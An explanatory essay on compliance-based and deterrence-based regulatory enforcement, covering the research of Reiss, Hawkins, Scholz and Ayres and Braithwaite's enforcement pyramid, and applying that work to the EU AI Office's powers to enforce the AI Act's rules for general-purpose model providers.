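# Compliance and deterrence styles of enforcement and their use by AI regulators

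## How enforcement by persuasion and enforcement by punishment work

Regulatory enforcement is how public agencies make firms obey the law on matters such as pollution, workplace safety, medicines and, more recently, artificial intelligence. When an agency finds a breach, its officers can explain the rule, agree on a remedy and give the firm time to fix the problem, which scholars call the compliance style. They can also collect evidence, establish who is to blame and seek a penalty, which is called the deterrence style. Most agencies use some of both, and scholars have long disagreed about the balance between them.

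The European Union's AI Act of 2024 divides enforcement between two levels of government. The European Commission's AI Office supervises companies that provide general-purpose AI models (models that can do a wide range of tasks and be built into many products), while national authorities enforce the rules for most other AI systems. Officials at both levels must choose between persuading companies to comply and punishing them for violations. The classic research on this choice studied the regulation of rivers, factories and paper mills.

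### Reiss's distinction

The Yale sociologist Albert Reiss gave the distinction its usual form, though writers disagree about when. The usual citation is to his 1984 chapter, but Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, the book that later combined the two styles, credit a paper he gave in 1980 at a seminar on police organisations in the Netherlands. Reiss (1983) had already described enforcement that secures conformity without processing and penalising violators, in a chapter with the same title as the seminar paper, *Policing of Organizational Life*. The idea therefore seems to date from 1980 and the standard text from 1984.

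Reiss gives the fullest comparison in *Organizations as Victims & Violators*, a report to the US National Institute of Justice that includes a chapter with the same title as the 1984 text. In this account, both systems are meant to get people to obey the law, but they use different methods. A compliance system induces firms to conform, or removes the conditions that lead to violations, so that officials need not detect and punish anyone. Under a deterrence system, officials detect violations, determine who was responsible and penalise them, hoping to discourage them and others like them from future violations.

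Officials therefore do different daily work in the two systems. In a compliance system, inspectors look for problems such as an unlit emergency exit sign or a blocked drain. Reiss calls these technical violations, which have not yet hurt anyone but make harm more likely. Officers in a deterrence system mostly wait for reports of actual harm and then look for the culprit. Compliance agencies measure success by the number of organisations that meet the standard, while deterrence agencies count the violations they have detected and the violators they have punished.

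The two styles differ most sharply over penalties. In a compliance system, a penalty is mainly a threat, which officials suspend or withdraw once the firm conforms. For such a system, Reiss writes, having to carry out the threat is "a mark of its failure to secure conformity with law", whereas in a deterrence system the same fine is a mark of success. *Competing Visions* (Rechtschaffen, 2000), a study of the struggle between the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the states over enforcement, quotes a Virginia official who told Congress that enforcement action means "failure", while the EPA was publicising its enforcement actions and penalties as achievements. Comparing the number of fines each imposed would therefore have revealed very little about how well either was doing.

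The compliance style is not confined to administrative law, nor the deterrence style to criminal law. A criminal court that grants probation withholds punishment to see whether the offender will conform, and a judge who awards triple damages in a private lawsuit may intend to punish. For Reiss, the choice of style depends more on the kind of harm and the kind of offender. Officials lean towards compliance where they need to prevent harm because punishment would come too late to be useful. Reiss gives the examples of radiation, gene splicing and the drug thalidomide. They also lean towards compliance where the possible offenders are organisations that they can identify and monitor. Deterrence suits scattered individuals whose offences nobody can predict.

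### Hawkins and the water pollution officers

*Environment and Enforcement* (Hawkins, 1984) is the best-known account of the compliance style in practice. It draws on the sociologist Keith Hawkins's 30 months of fieldwork with pollution officers at two English regional water authorities. Hawkins called the two poles of enforcement a "compliance strategy", which is conciliatory and relies on bargaining, and a "sanctioning strategy", which is accusatory and is concerned with whether someone has broken a law and whether officials can catch the offender. The officers he observed relied overwhelmingly on bargaining.

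The officers could enforce a severe law. An Act of 1951 made it an offence to pollute a river, or to discharge into one without the water authority's consent. Companies and individuals were both strictly liable, so a prosecutor did not have to prove intent. But the statutes contained almost no detail about how much of each substance was too much. Each water authority settled that by negotiating a separate consent with each discharger. *Compliance Without Coercion* (Reiss, 1985), a review of the book, points out that every polluter therefore had a chance to influence its own standard and the time it had to meet it.

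Bargaining continued after the authority had granted the consent. In practice, officers used "pollution" to mean a discharge that they felt obliged to do something about. They often overlooked discharges that exceeded the consent if these stayed within tolerable limits, did not attract public attention and did not encourage a repeat. Sympathy also made them lenient with family farms, for which a remedy could be ruinously expensive. They expected more of a company that could control its waste better without unduly harming its competitive position.

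When an officer did decide to act, the polluter had to clean up but could negotiate how soon, by what means and how far. Negotiating took patience, because officers had to check the same sites repeatedly and found the work easier where there was goodwill. Officers also had to work out whom to bargain with. In a large firm, the person legally responsible was probably not the one who ran the process, and almost certainly not the one whose action had polluted the river.

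The officers' only leverage came from what Hawkins calls "bargain and bluff". An officer would offer terms and imply that refusal would lead to prosecution and a serious penalty. Often neither was likely. The courts were slow and the penalties light, and the officers knew this. In Reiss's reading of the evidence, they misrepresented both the likelihood and the severity of a penalty, and a polluter who knew the true figures might well have preferred to keep polluting.

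Prosecution was a last resort. Hawkins found that the authorities kept it for polluters whose conduct the officers judged morally bad. A discharge caused by a burst pipe might be the same offence in law as one caused by contempt for the rules, but only the second was likely to end in court.

Reiss admired the book and drew a warning from it. Lawmakers who tell officers to secure compliance but give them weak powers to do it should expect those officers to exaggerate their threats and drift into misusing their authority. He recommended giving officers powers that fit the task and then holding them accountable for how they use them. The warning applies to any agency whose formal powers are weaker in practice than on paper.

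Reiss also doubted that bargaining is as typical of the compliance style as Hawkins's work might suggest. Customs officers hold goods until someone pays the duty, rather than haggling over it, and a car that fails its safety inspection comes back for another. Researchers who accompany inspectors see a lot of bargaining because inspectors spend their time on firms that break the rules, and because field studies often take place while an agency's standards are new. Reiss notes that new law generally needs a long shakedown period. This seems relevant to the AI Act, since much of the negotiation in its early years may reflect the newness of the rules more than the regulators' settled habits.

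### The deterrence calculation

Hawkins's officers bluffed about two quantities, the chance of a penalty and its size. The economic theory of deterrence rests on the same two. It goes back to Jeremy Bentham, and the economist Gary Becker restated it in modern form in 1968. A firm that cares only about profit will obey a rule when

*p* × *F* > *G*

where *p* is the probability that the authorities will catch and punish the breach, *F* is the penalty and *G* is what the firm gains by the breach. Suppose a firm would save 2 million euros by skipping a required test, and has a 10% chance of being punished for it. A penalty of 5 million sounds heavy next to a saving of 2 million, but the firm should expect to pay only 500,000 on average, so it skips the test. The penalty has to exceed 20 million before obedience pays.

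A regulator that bluffs tries to make the polluter believe the expected penalty, *p* × *F*, is higher than it is. Bluffing takes few resources, and it works until someone challenges it.

In theory, deterrence depends only on the chance of being fined multiplied by the size of the fine, so an agency could save money by cutting inspections and raising fines to match. Rechtschaffen attributes this proposal to some economists. In practice, a company may pass a fine on to its customers, and if the fine is too large for that, it falls on people who did nothing wrong. Reiss observes that these people, or those who speak for them, then press politicians to reduce the penalty.

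The formula leaves out much more. Scholz, a political scientist who had spent two decades testing deterrence models, lists four assumptions behind the simple version in his review *Enforcement Policy and Corporate Misconduct* (1997): firms are fully informed and maximise their own benefit, the law defines misconduct unambiguously, legal punishment is the main reason firms comply, and agencies detect and punish as well as their resources allow. Scholz still thought the model powerful where these assumptions hold, but he had come to believe that they cover only a small part of enforcement.

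The assumption about motives has drawn the most attention. Even a purely selfish firm has more to lose than the fine, since a conviction can bring lawsuits, bad publicity and closer scrutiny. And many managers are not purely selfish. *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence* collects reasons from earlier research to expect threats to work only on managers who think about sanctions at all, have a stake in the profits, and feel no moral commitment to obey anyway. *Why Do Corporations Obey Environmental Law*, a US study of punitive and cooperative strategies, found that formal legal sanctions substantially affected managers' decisions, but so did managers' own ethical judgements and the firm's internal compliance systems. So *p* and *F* matter, but an agency cannot predict a firm's behaviour from them alone.

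### Does the compliance style excuse business crime?

If some firms calculate whether breaking the law is worthwhile, officers who bargain and bluff may be letting them get away with it. The British scholars Frank Pearce and Steve Tombs made this charge in the *British Journal of Criminology* in 1990, criticizing Hawkins among others. They argued that students of the compliance style had adopted the regulators' own flattering picture of business, in which most firms mean well and most breaches come from muddle. In their view, pressure to make profits gives firms every reason to cut corners, and the results include deaths and injuries. They argued that treating such breaches as matters for advice gives business a leniency that burglars don't get, and they wanted stricter policing and much readier punishment.

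Hawkins replied in the same journal that his critics had attacked a position he didn't hold, since he had described and explained what inspectors do without recommending it. The compliance style also keeps punishment available, because the bargaining depends on the possibility of prosecution.

The reply is partly fair. But Reiss quotes a line from the book saying that a compliance strategy works "because it does not use the formal processes of law", which seems to go beyond description. The harder problem is that neither side had the evidence to settle the matter. A researcher who accompanies officers on their rounds can learn how they think, but not how much cleaner the river would have been if they had prosecuted every time. Ayres and Braithwaite describe academics, both free-market economists and radical criminologists, who took regulators' fondness for persuasion as proof that industry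 had captured them. They also describe regulators who took the academics' fondness for punishment as proof that academics had never had to get results.

### What happens after a penalty

Better evidence comes from studies that follow firms before and after an agency acts. *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) examined 217 large pulp and paper mills in the United States, which reported their discharges of two common water pollutants every month. The data covered 23 regulatory jurisdictions from 1988 to 1996 and included 2,132 inspections, 423 violations, 44 formal orders or notices without a fine, and only 24 fines. The study estimated how the chance of a violation changed after each kind of action, controlling for factors such as mill size, season, state and the tendency of inspectors to visit the worst offenders.

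In the year after a mill was fined, violations across the whole state fell by about two-thirds. Nearly all of that drop came from a general effect on mills under the same regulator, whose violations fell by about 64%. Adding the fined mill's own extra response brought the total only to 67%. In the second year the general effect shrank to about 27%. Shimshack and Ward explain the general effect by the regulator's reputation. Managers do not know how tough their regulator is, so they watch what happens to neighbouring mills and revise their guess. Earlier studies had looked only at the punished plant, and on these figures they would have missed most of the benefit.

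The fines averaged $48,000, and the smallest was $500. Spread over all 423 violations, they come to about $2,700 each, which does not look like much of a deterrent for a paper mill. Yet in a typical month only about 2% of mills were in violation. Either compliance cost very little, or the mills had other reasons to comply, or managers feared much more than the average fine. Whether a mill was fined also seems to have mattered more than the size of the fine. A 1% larger fine went with a violation rate only 0.11% lower, so doubling a fine would have cut violations by less than a tenth.

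The direction of the effect seems solid, but the exact size of the two-thirds drop is less certain. The estimate rests on 24 fines by eight authorities and on emissions that the mills measured themselves, though Shimshack and Ward found no sign that mills reported differently when an inspector was present. A crude comparison of years that followed a fine with other years gives a similar drop, 62%. But a regulator who starts to fine may also become tougher in unrecorded ways, such as taking a sharper tone on the telephone, and the whole effect would then be wrongly attributed to the fine.

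The formal orders and notices without a fine had no detectable effect, at the mill that received them or elsewhere. Shimshack and Ward rightly take this as evidence against enforcement without "teeth". But it doesn't quite test the approach of Hawkins's officers, because a formal notice of non-compliance is a legal document, and the data don't cover the patient visits and negotiated timetables of the compliance style. Rechtschaffen, who favoured deterrence, conceded that there was relatively little evidence for or against programmes of advice and assistance.

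The workplace-safety studies that Scholz reviews suggest a similar conclusion about the size of penalties, but with a different explanation. He and the economist Wayne Gray examined whether later safety at plants inspected by the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) was related to whether inspectors had imposed a penalty and how large it was. Safety improved after a penalty, but the amount hardly mattered, which is a problem for a theory in which *F* is half of the calculation. Scholz reports the direction of these effects without percentages, so one cannot compare them with the figures from the paper mills.

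Scholz's explanation is that busy managers deal with whatever is most pressing, so a hazard that has not yet hurt anybody can grow well past the point they would accept if they thought about it. A penalty draws their attention to the hazard, and they fix it because accidents are expensive. The fine itself, which Scholz calls minuscule, has little to do with it. On this view, a penalty works partly by informing managers, which is how the compliance style supposes that advice works. The same might be true of some of the paper mills, where news of a neighbour's fine could have prompted managers to check their own equipment.

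Penalty size may still matter, because the finding covers only small fines and cannot show what a very large one would do. Scholz limits the finding to the normal range of administrative penalties, which was narrow at OSHA. By Ayres and Braithwaite's count, the agency assessed no civil penalty above $100,000 under Presidents Nixon and Ford, four under Carter and none in Reagan's first term.

Scholz's review also reports that workplace injuries fell more where OSHA's officers cooperated with most firms and punished rarely but severely than where they relied on deterrence throughout. This complicates the choice between the two styles, because the more effective approach combined them.

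## The enforcement pyramid and the case for combining both styles

If cooperation backed by rare but severe punishment works better than either style alone, regulators need to know when to cooperate and when to punish. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that the regulator's response should depend on how the firm or industry behaves, which they call responsive regulation. The regulator cooperates first, gets tougher with firms that take advantage of this, and eases off when they reform.

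### Why neither style works alone

The argument starts with why business people obey the law. Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist, had interviewed executives and accompanied inspectors in coal mines, drug companies and nursing homes. Some of the managers he met cared only about money, while others took expensive steps without any legal threat. Even where the authorities never prosecuted, nursing homes run for profit often agreed to costly changes, and their managers gave reasons such as "because it is the law". Often the same person had both motives, and which one prevailed varied from day to day.

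Calculating firms will therefore exploit a regulator who only persuades. A regulator who mostly punishes, however, insults managers who were trying to behave well. Ayres and Braithwaite give the example of Smith, a taxpayer who honestly misreads a rule. When the auditor treats him as a cheat, Smith stops trying to understand the law and sets out to beat the tax office. Punishment also costs more than persuasion. A mining inspectorate that prosecutes first will spend more time in court than in mines. Firms that expect prosecution also learn to hunt for loopholes, which lawmakers then try to close with ever more detailed rules.

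Drawing on his experience at the US Office of Price Administration in the Second World War, Chester Bowles estimated that 20% of firms would obey any rule unconditionally and 5% would try to evade it. The other 75% would probably obey, but only if the threat to the dishonest 5% was credible. These figures are an administrator's impressions rather than measurements. If they are roughly right, penalties matter mainly for their effect on the large group of firms that are never penalized.

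### Regulation as a repeated game

Scholz had reached a similar conclusion in 1984 while assuming that firms care only about cost. He modelled regulation as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, but both do worse if both cheat than if both cooperate. In his example, a factory emits sulphur. If both sides cooperate, the regulator overlooks technical breaches and the firm cuts pollution by a cheaper method of its own, spending $2 million to remove 100 tons. If the firm cheats while the regulator cooperates, it spends $1 million and removes only 50 tons.

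The regulator can also cheat by letting the firm adopt the new method and then insisting on the legally required equipment as well, which removes 125 tons and costs the firm $4 million. If the two are hostile from the start, the firm spends $3 million to remove 75 tons.

The logic is easier to follow with small made-up numbers for the firm's payoff, where higher is better:

| | Regulator cooperates | Regulator punishes |
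|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | 3 | 0 |
| Firm cheats | 5 | 1 |

Suppose the regulator plays tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the firm's previous move. In a single round, a firm earns 5 by cheating and 3 by complying. Over five rounds, a firm that always cheats earns 5 once and then 1 four times, for a total of 9, while a firm that always complies earns 3 each time, for a total of 15.

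The result depends on the firm not knowing when the relationship will end. A firm that knew the fifth round was the last could comply four times, cheat once and collect 17. If δ is the chance, after each round, that there will be another, the firm expects to earn more from steady compliance than from steady cheating when

3 / (1 − δ) > 5 + δ / (1 − δ)

which simplifies to δ > ½. With these payoffs, steady cheating pays only if the firm is more likely than not to be dealing with the regulator for the last time.

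Forgiveness matters as much as retaliation. A firm that expects hostility whatever it does has no reason to reform, but under tit-for-tat the regulator cooperates again after one round of compliance. Braithwaite recommended the same strategy because he thought that trust encourages managers to behave responsibly. In *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, he takes the agreement between the two accounts as a sign that the idea is robust. The agreement makes the idea less dependent on one view of human nature, but in both accounts the regulator must be able to see what the firm is doing.

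### The two pyramids

Tit-for-tat has only two responses, and Ayres and Braithwaite replace them with a series of increasingly severe ones, drawn as a pyramid. The width of each layer represents its share of all enforcement activity. At the base, the widest layer, officers try to persuade the firm to comply. If persuasion fails, they send a warning letter, then impose a civil penalty, which is a fine that needs no criminal conviction, and then turn to criminal prosecution. If the firm still resists, the regulator suspends its licence or temporarily shuts the plant, and at the tip it revokes the licence permanently. The layers differ from field to field, and Ayres and Braithwaite think this set would suit workplace safety or pollution but not banking.

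Gradual escalation addresses a weakness in ordinary bargaining, where a firm may hold out even when compliance is cheap because delay postpones the expense and may win concessions. If each month of delay brings a harsher response, the firm no longer gains by holding out. Revoking a licence, the sanction at the top of the pyramid, also works on firms that no fine would deter, because it stops them from doing further harm whatever their motives.

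A second pyramid applies to whole industries. The government first lets an industry regulate itself. If that goes badly, it moves to "enforced self-regulation", in which each firm writes its own rules, a public body approves them, and the state enforces them if the firm does not. The next level is ordinary government rules with punishment at the regulator's discretion, and the top level is rules with automatic punishment. Ayres and Braithwaite compare moving to the top level to an army burning its bridges, because it shows the government can no longer back down. The threat of moving up gives trade associations a reason to discipline members whose conduct could bring stricter rules on the whole industry.

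Both pyramids need usable steps in the middle. Ayres and Braithwaite imagine five offences of rising seriousness, A to E, and a law with only two punishments, which the public thinks fit C and D. Both punishments are too harsh for A and B, so in practice the regulator cannot punish those offences. They are also too mild for E, so a bold enough firm may find it worth committing. The law therefore needs at least three more sanctions, suited to A, B and E.

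If a regulator's only real power is to take a television station off the air, it can hardly use that power over a minor breach, and the station knows this. Giving a regulator a more drastic formal power can therefore lead to less enforcement.

### The benign big gun

Severe powers still have a place at the top of the pyramid. Braithwaite and Peter Grabosky had sorted 96 Australian regulatory agencies by how they enforced the law, and the agencies in one cluster had enormous powers but hardly ever used them or prosecuted anyone. The Reserve Bank could take over banks, the Broadcasting Tribunal could revoke licences, and oil and gas regulators could halt production on rigs. A lawyer for a consumer group called the Tribunal's approach "regulation by raised eyebrows".

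Ayres and Braithwaite call such an agency a benign big gun. They hypothesize that the more severe a regulator's ultimate sanction, the more of its work it can do by persuasion, provided it also plays tit-for-tat and has a range of lesser sanctions.

The Australian data cannot show whether this is true, because they lack an adequate measure of whether the agencies achieved their goals. The pattern may also have another explanation. In the same study, agencies prosecuted less when they regulated few companies in a single industry and sent the same inspectors back to them. A central bank that deals with few banks may rely on persuasion because it knows them well, and how strong its powers are may have little to do with it.

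How powerful a regulator appears may matter more than its legal powers. Hawkins's officers had weak sanctions and worked hard to seem formidable, and Ayres and Braithwaite accept that firms respond to the power they think a regulator has. They suggest that one well-publicised victory over a large company could give a regulator a reputation for power that lasts for years. Such a reputation is also easy to damage. In 1987 the Broadcasting Tribunal's own chairman called it "a toothless tiger" because of gaps in its legislation, and the newspapers repeated the phrase.

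Ayres and Braithwaite cite the US workplace-safety agency, OSHA, as an example of the reverse approach. In their view, its constant "flea-bite" fines damaged cooperation without deterring anyone. This is hard to reconcile with Scholz and Gray's finding that safety improved after even small penalties, unless such fines annoy managers but still make them check the machinery.

Conditions that help cooperation grow, such as repeated meetings between the same inspector and the same few firms, also make it easier for an industry to capture its regulator, so that officials serve the firms they oversee. To guard against this, Ayres and Braithwaite propose tripartism, which makes a public interest group a third player. The group sees all the information the regulator has, takes part in negotiations, and can sue or prosecute if the regulator fails to act without good reason. In workplace safety, the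 group could be an elected union representative. Since firms could capture the group as well, rival groups must be able to compete for its place. Critics worry that such groups would become shadow regulators or bring decisions to a halt.

### Where the pyramid breaks down

*Really Responsive Regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2008), which draws on some fifty interviews at Britain's environment department, contains the fullest list of objections to the pyramid. Baldwin and Black regard the pyramid as a considerable advance on committing to a single style, but think it leaves out much of what regulators struggle with.

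Under the payoffs above, a calculating firm that expects never to meet the regulator again will cheat, and some regulators rarely meet the same firm twice. Ayres and Braithwaite concede this, but reply that automatic punishment costs too much to use for any but the most serious offences, so for the rest the state may still do best by relying on those who are willing to comply. The paper-mill study suggests another reply, since mills learned from fines on their neighbours. Such learning would help where firms hear about one another, but probably not with a fraudster who is passing through.

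Other firms meet the regulator often and still fail to respond. Inspectors told Braithwaite's team about nursing-home owners who resented government orders so much that they let officials close them down. The top level of the pyramid is meant for such cases. Baldwin and Black argue more broadly that competition and industry culture often influence firms more than regulators do. If most offenders in a field are known to ignore advice, starting with advice wastes time.

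Braithwaite later came closer to this view. He proposed negotiation for well-meaning firms, deterrence for calculating ones and loss of licence for the incompetent or irrational, though regulators would still start with a conversation. But sorting firms this way is difficult. He and Ayres had observed that a company could look unscrupulous one month and responsible the next.

Where a breach could be catastrophic, a regulator may have to start with the sanctions near the top of the pyramid. The usual defence of starting with persuasion, that firms comply more willingly when they feel fairly treated, is weak when the harm cannot be undone. A better answer is to use the severe power earlier. Drug regulators, which belonged to the benign big gun cluster, can keep a product off the market, so they bargain with firms before the public is exposed.

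The legal scholar Karen Yeung raises a related problem of fairness. The pyramid ties the regulator's response to the firm's cooperation, so a firm that does widespread damage and then cooperates may be treated more leniently than an uncooperative firm with a trivial breach. Guidelines can limit this, but they leave regulators somewhat less flexibility.

Undetected breaches are a more basic problem. If nobody notices a firm's cheating, a regulator playing tit-for-tat never retaliates, and the firm earns 5 in every round of the game, or 25 over five rounds. Baldwin and Black give the example of sea fishing, where boats move over huge areas, inspectors see only a small proportion of landings, and the quota system relies on fishermen to report their own catches. Britain's National Audit Office concluded in 2003 that the number of undetected infringements was "impossible to determine".

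Ayres and Braithwaite's best answer is that people inside a firm tell friendly inspectors more. In the nursing homes they studied, staff gave inspectors a useful tip on almost every visit, and mine safety directors would take an inspector aside to point out a hazard that head office had refused to fix. This depends on insiders wanting the rule enforced. Fishermen thought it unnatural to throw dead fish back into the sea to stay within a quota, so a crew might not want to report a skipper who brought the fish ashore instead.

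Even a regulator that detects a breach may not move up the pyramid to tougher sanctions. Mascini (2013) writes in *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?* that gradual escalation has proved challenging in many respects, and Baldwin and Black explain some of the reasons. An agency may lack the middle sanctions, fear a political backlash, or expect the courts to impose trivial fines. When several agencies share the work, a firm may not know whose warning to take seriously. In Britain, for example, the environment department, local councils and the police all dealt with illegal waste dumping. Returning to persuasion after a prosecution is also hard, because the prosecution can damage the relationship on which persuasion depends.

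Ayres and Braithwaite reply that these problems are reasons to build a better pyramid, with sanctions that officials can use without going to court and plenty of warning before each step. Their reply answers the complaint about missing sanctions better than the one about politics. Mascini suggests that the pyramid became popular partly because it endorsed the professional freedom that officials already wanted, which would help explain why it spread so widely even though it is difficult to carry out.

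### What the pooled evidence shows

*Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) is the most systematic attempt to compare single and combined measures. It found 265 eligible studies of legal measures against corporate offending, though many did not report the figures needed for pooling. It grouped the results into laws, punitive sanctions, regulatory policy (such as inspections and agency budgets), actions without punishment, and combined measures. It calculated separate averages for individuals, companies and geographic areas, and kept studies of a single point in time apart from those that followed offending over time.

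Of the 25 averages they calculated, 16 were in the direction of deterrence, but only four were statistically significant. Those four included the only two averages for combined measures, one for individuals and one for companies. Punitive sanctions alone showed no consistent effect. For companies, regulatory policy had a strong deterrent effect in eight studies that compared groups but none in eighteen that measured correlations. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), a later version of the review, used 80 results from 58 studies and again found that regulatory policy was the only single measure with a significant effect on companies, though not a consistent one.

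Simpson and colleagues consider the result for combined measures consistent with the enforcement pyramid, but it supports the pyramid only weakly. The average correlation for companies was 0.11, so the measures accounted for only about 1% of the variation in offending. The average correlation for punitive sanctions alone was 0.08, and the margins of error overlap almost entirely. Each study behind the averages for combined measures looked at a single point in time, so none can show that enforcement came before compliance.

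"Combined" was also a loose term for any study that merged several measures into one, for instance by adding together a manager's estimates of the chances of inspection and prosecution. A study could count even if no regulator had moved from inspection to prosecution. Braithwaite (2016), in *In Search of Donald Campbell*, welcomed the review but noted that the available studies were limited for most of its tests.

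Official records may also miss much of what regulators do. *Why Do Corporations Obey Environmental Law* studied US permits to discharge waste into water, using company records, a survey of managers and interviews with twelve inspectors in two states. The inspectors described mixing the two styles. They gave technical advice and used their good relations with plant staff to get problems fixed, and they thought this worked better because formal sanctions were available. But officials recorded only some of this activity, and even less of it reached the national database.

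The researchers analysed that database and found little evidence that either style deterred companies. The worst polluters received more inspections and sanctions, but these had little effect on whether they offended again. This does not contradict the paper-mill study, because an analysis of repeat offending does not measure whether enforcement against one plant deters others nearby, and some inspectors said that plant staff often heard about enforcement against their neighbours.

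The managers' survey, which asked managers how they would act in invented situations, was more encouraging. In a related analysis, *An empirical assessment of corporate environmental crime-control strategies* (Simpson, Gibbs and colleagues, 2013) found that the most effective influences on managers' intentions were credible legal sanctions and the prospect that people who mattered to them, including business associates, would find out. Intentions are easier to change than conduct, though, and in most comparisons the 2014 review could make, deterrence looked stronger in self-reports than in official records.

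## How the EU AI Office can enforce the rules for general-purpose AI models

The AI Office's powers closely resemble the enforcement pyramid. Its possible responses to a breach range from an informal question to an order to take a model off the European market. It has held these powers only since August 2026, and it supervises a small number of companies, some of them among the largest in the world.

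### What model providers must do

Under Article 53 of the AI Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build products on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 adds duties for providers of the most advanced models, which may pose "systemic risks". The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control among these risks. These providers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain good cybersecurity.

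Providers' duties began to apply in August 2025, though WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes a transition period for models that were already on the market. The Office could not punish providers for neglecting these duties until its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026.

### The steps of the pyramid

In the view of Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the Act's three main enforcement powers form a sequence of increasing severity. With the voluntary code below them and the fines that back them up, they make a pyramid of six steps:

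| Step, from the base up | Article | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Code of practice and informal exchange | 56 | None, since both are voluntary |
| Request for information | 91 | No earlier step needed |
| Evaluation of the model | 92 | Insufficient information, or an alert from the Scientific Panel |
| Structured dialogue and binding commitments | 92, 93 | At the Office's choice |
| Orders to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | 93 | A breach or a serious systemic risk |
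| Fine | 101 | Intent or negligence, and a hearing first |

The code of practice is a voluntary guide to meeting the duties. According to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), its signatories by July 2026 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. X had signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta had not signed at all. The Commission has promised to trust signatories more and to send other providers more requests for information. It must also take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine, so they can affect penalties at the top of the enforcement pyramid.

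A request for information is the first formal step. If a company ignores it, the Commission can send a second request and then fine the company if it still does not answer, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission can also fine a company for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

If the answers are not enough, the Office can test the model. It can also do so after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise on enforcement. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which came into force in August, sets out the procedure. The Commission first issues a decision that specifies what access it needs, by what technical means and by when. It can ask for far more access than a customer gets, including to the source code, the model's weights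 (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and the computers that host it. It can also require the provider to switch off logging so that the company cannot record what the evaluators do.

Outside experts may carry out the tests. The Commission must consider whether an expert has had contracts with this or any other provider in at least the previous 12 months, and the provider can object that an expert is not independent. These precautions are sensible but may be hard to satisfy. Christoph points out that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess the most advanced models, and some of them have probably worked for the companies that make those models.

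Structured dialogue is the closest the Act comes to the bargaining that Hawkins observed. The Office can invite a provider to talk before it asks for access or orders measures. If the provider offers commitments to deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make those commitments legally binding and take no further action. The officers Hawkins studied had to enforce their bargains largely by bluff, whereas the Commission can reopen a closed case if a provider breaks a binding commitment.

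Euractiv describes fines as the last resort, but a recall is arguably more severe, because a company that pays a fine can keep selling the model.

### Where the law fixes the order

The Office can skip some of these steps, including the structured dialogue. It can also seek a fine for a breach of the Act without first ordering the provider to do anything, because Article 101 makes the breach itself a ground for a fine. The other grounds are failing to answer a request properly, refusing access to a model and disobeying an order.

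In an urgent case, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings for a fine. It needs only preliminary evidence of a breach, together with a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. This power partly answers the objection that a regulator should not start with persuasion where a breach could be catastrophic.

The law sets the order of steps much more strictly when the Commission wants to impose a fine. After opening proceedings, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of no more than 50 pages. The provider can ask to see the Commission's file, but other companies' business secrets are protected. The Commission then either imposes the fine or closes the case. To impose a fine, it must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently,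 a requirement that the English water authorities did not face. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The Commission has five years from a breach to impose a fine. A request for information or an invitation to a structured dialogue restarts that period, normally up to a limit of ten years. Providers therefore gain little by prolonging negotiations to run out the time limit. But companies replace their models far more often than every five years, so a late fine may concern a model that nobody uses any more.

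### How much the threats are worth

The European Commission's *Article 101*, the official online text of the fining power, sets the maximum fine at 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. The official text sets the same maximum for all four grounds for a fine, although Christoph gives a lower one of 1% for withholding information or access.

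Suppose a provider has a turnover of €20 billion. The largest possible fine is €600 million. If the provider thinks there is a 10% chance that the Commission will punish a breach, the expected fine is at most

0.10 × €600 million = €60 million

Suppose the provider could gain €200 million by releasing a model before it had finished assessing the risks. If the provider cared only about profit, the Commission would need more than a one-in-three chance of imposing the maximum fine to deter it, and a higher chance if the fine were smaller. Fines must be proportionate, so most would probably fall well below the maximum.

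The calculation is probably too pessimistic, because it leaves out a provider's other reasons to comply, such as the risk of lawsuits and lost customers.

Recall could cost a provider much more than a fine, but the threat of it will deter a provider only if the provider believes that the Commission would carry it out. Providers have good reason to doubt this, because recalling a popular model would also hurt the European businesses that had built products on it and could provoke the US government. When the Commission announced a fine of €890 million against Google under a different law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price".

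Recalling a model may also achieve little. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider could say it had fixed the problem, or that it had shut the model down and moved to another (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026). Pandit suggested the smaller step of restricting a model's internet access until the provider had dealt with the safety problem.

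The Office is better placed than Ayres and Braithwaite's television regulator because it has intermediate steps, such as restricting one version or function of a model. Nobody would believe a threat to recall a model over a late training-data summary. A recall threat is more believable against a provider that refuses to fix a model that has already done serious harm, and the Office could credibly threaten a restriction well before that point.

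### The first months of enforcement

In the year before August 2026, the Office worked with providers rather than against them. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents some of them, calls its approach "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A Commission official said in July that the Office meant to keep up a "constructive dialogue". That month, researchers and civil-society groups wrote to the Commission's leaders, urging them to use the new powers with "confidence and resolve".

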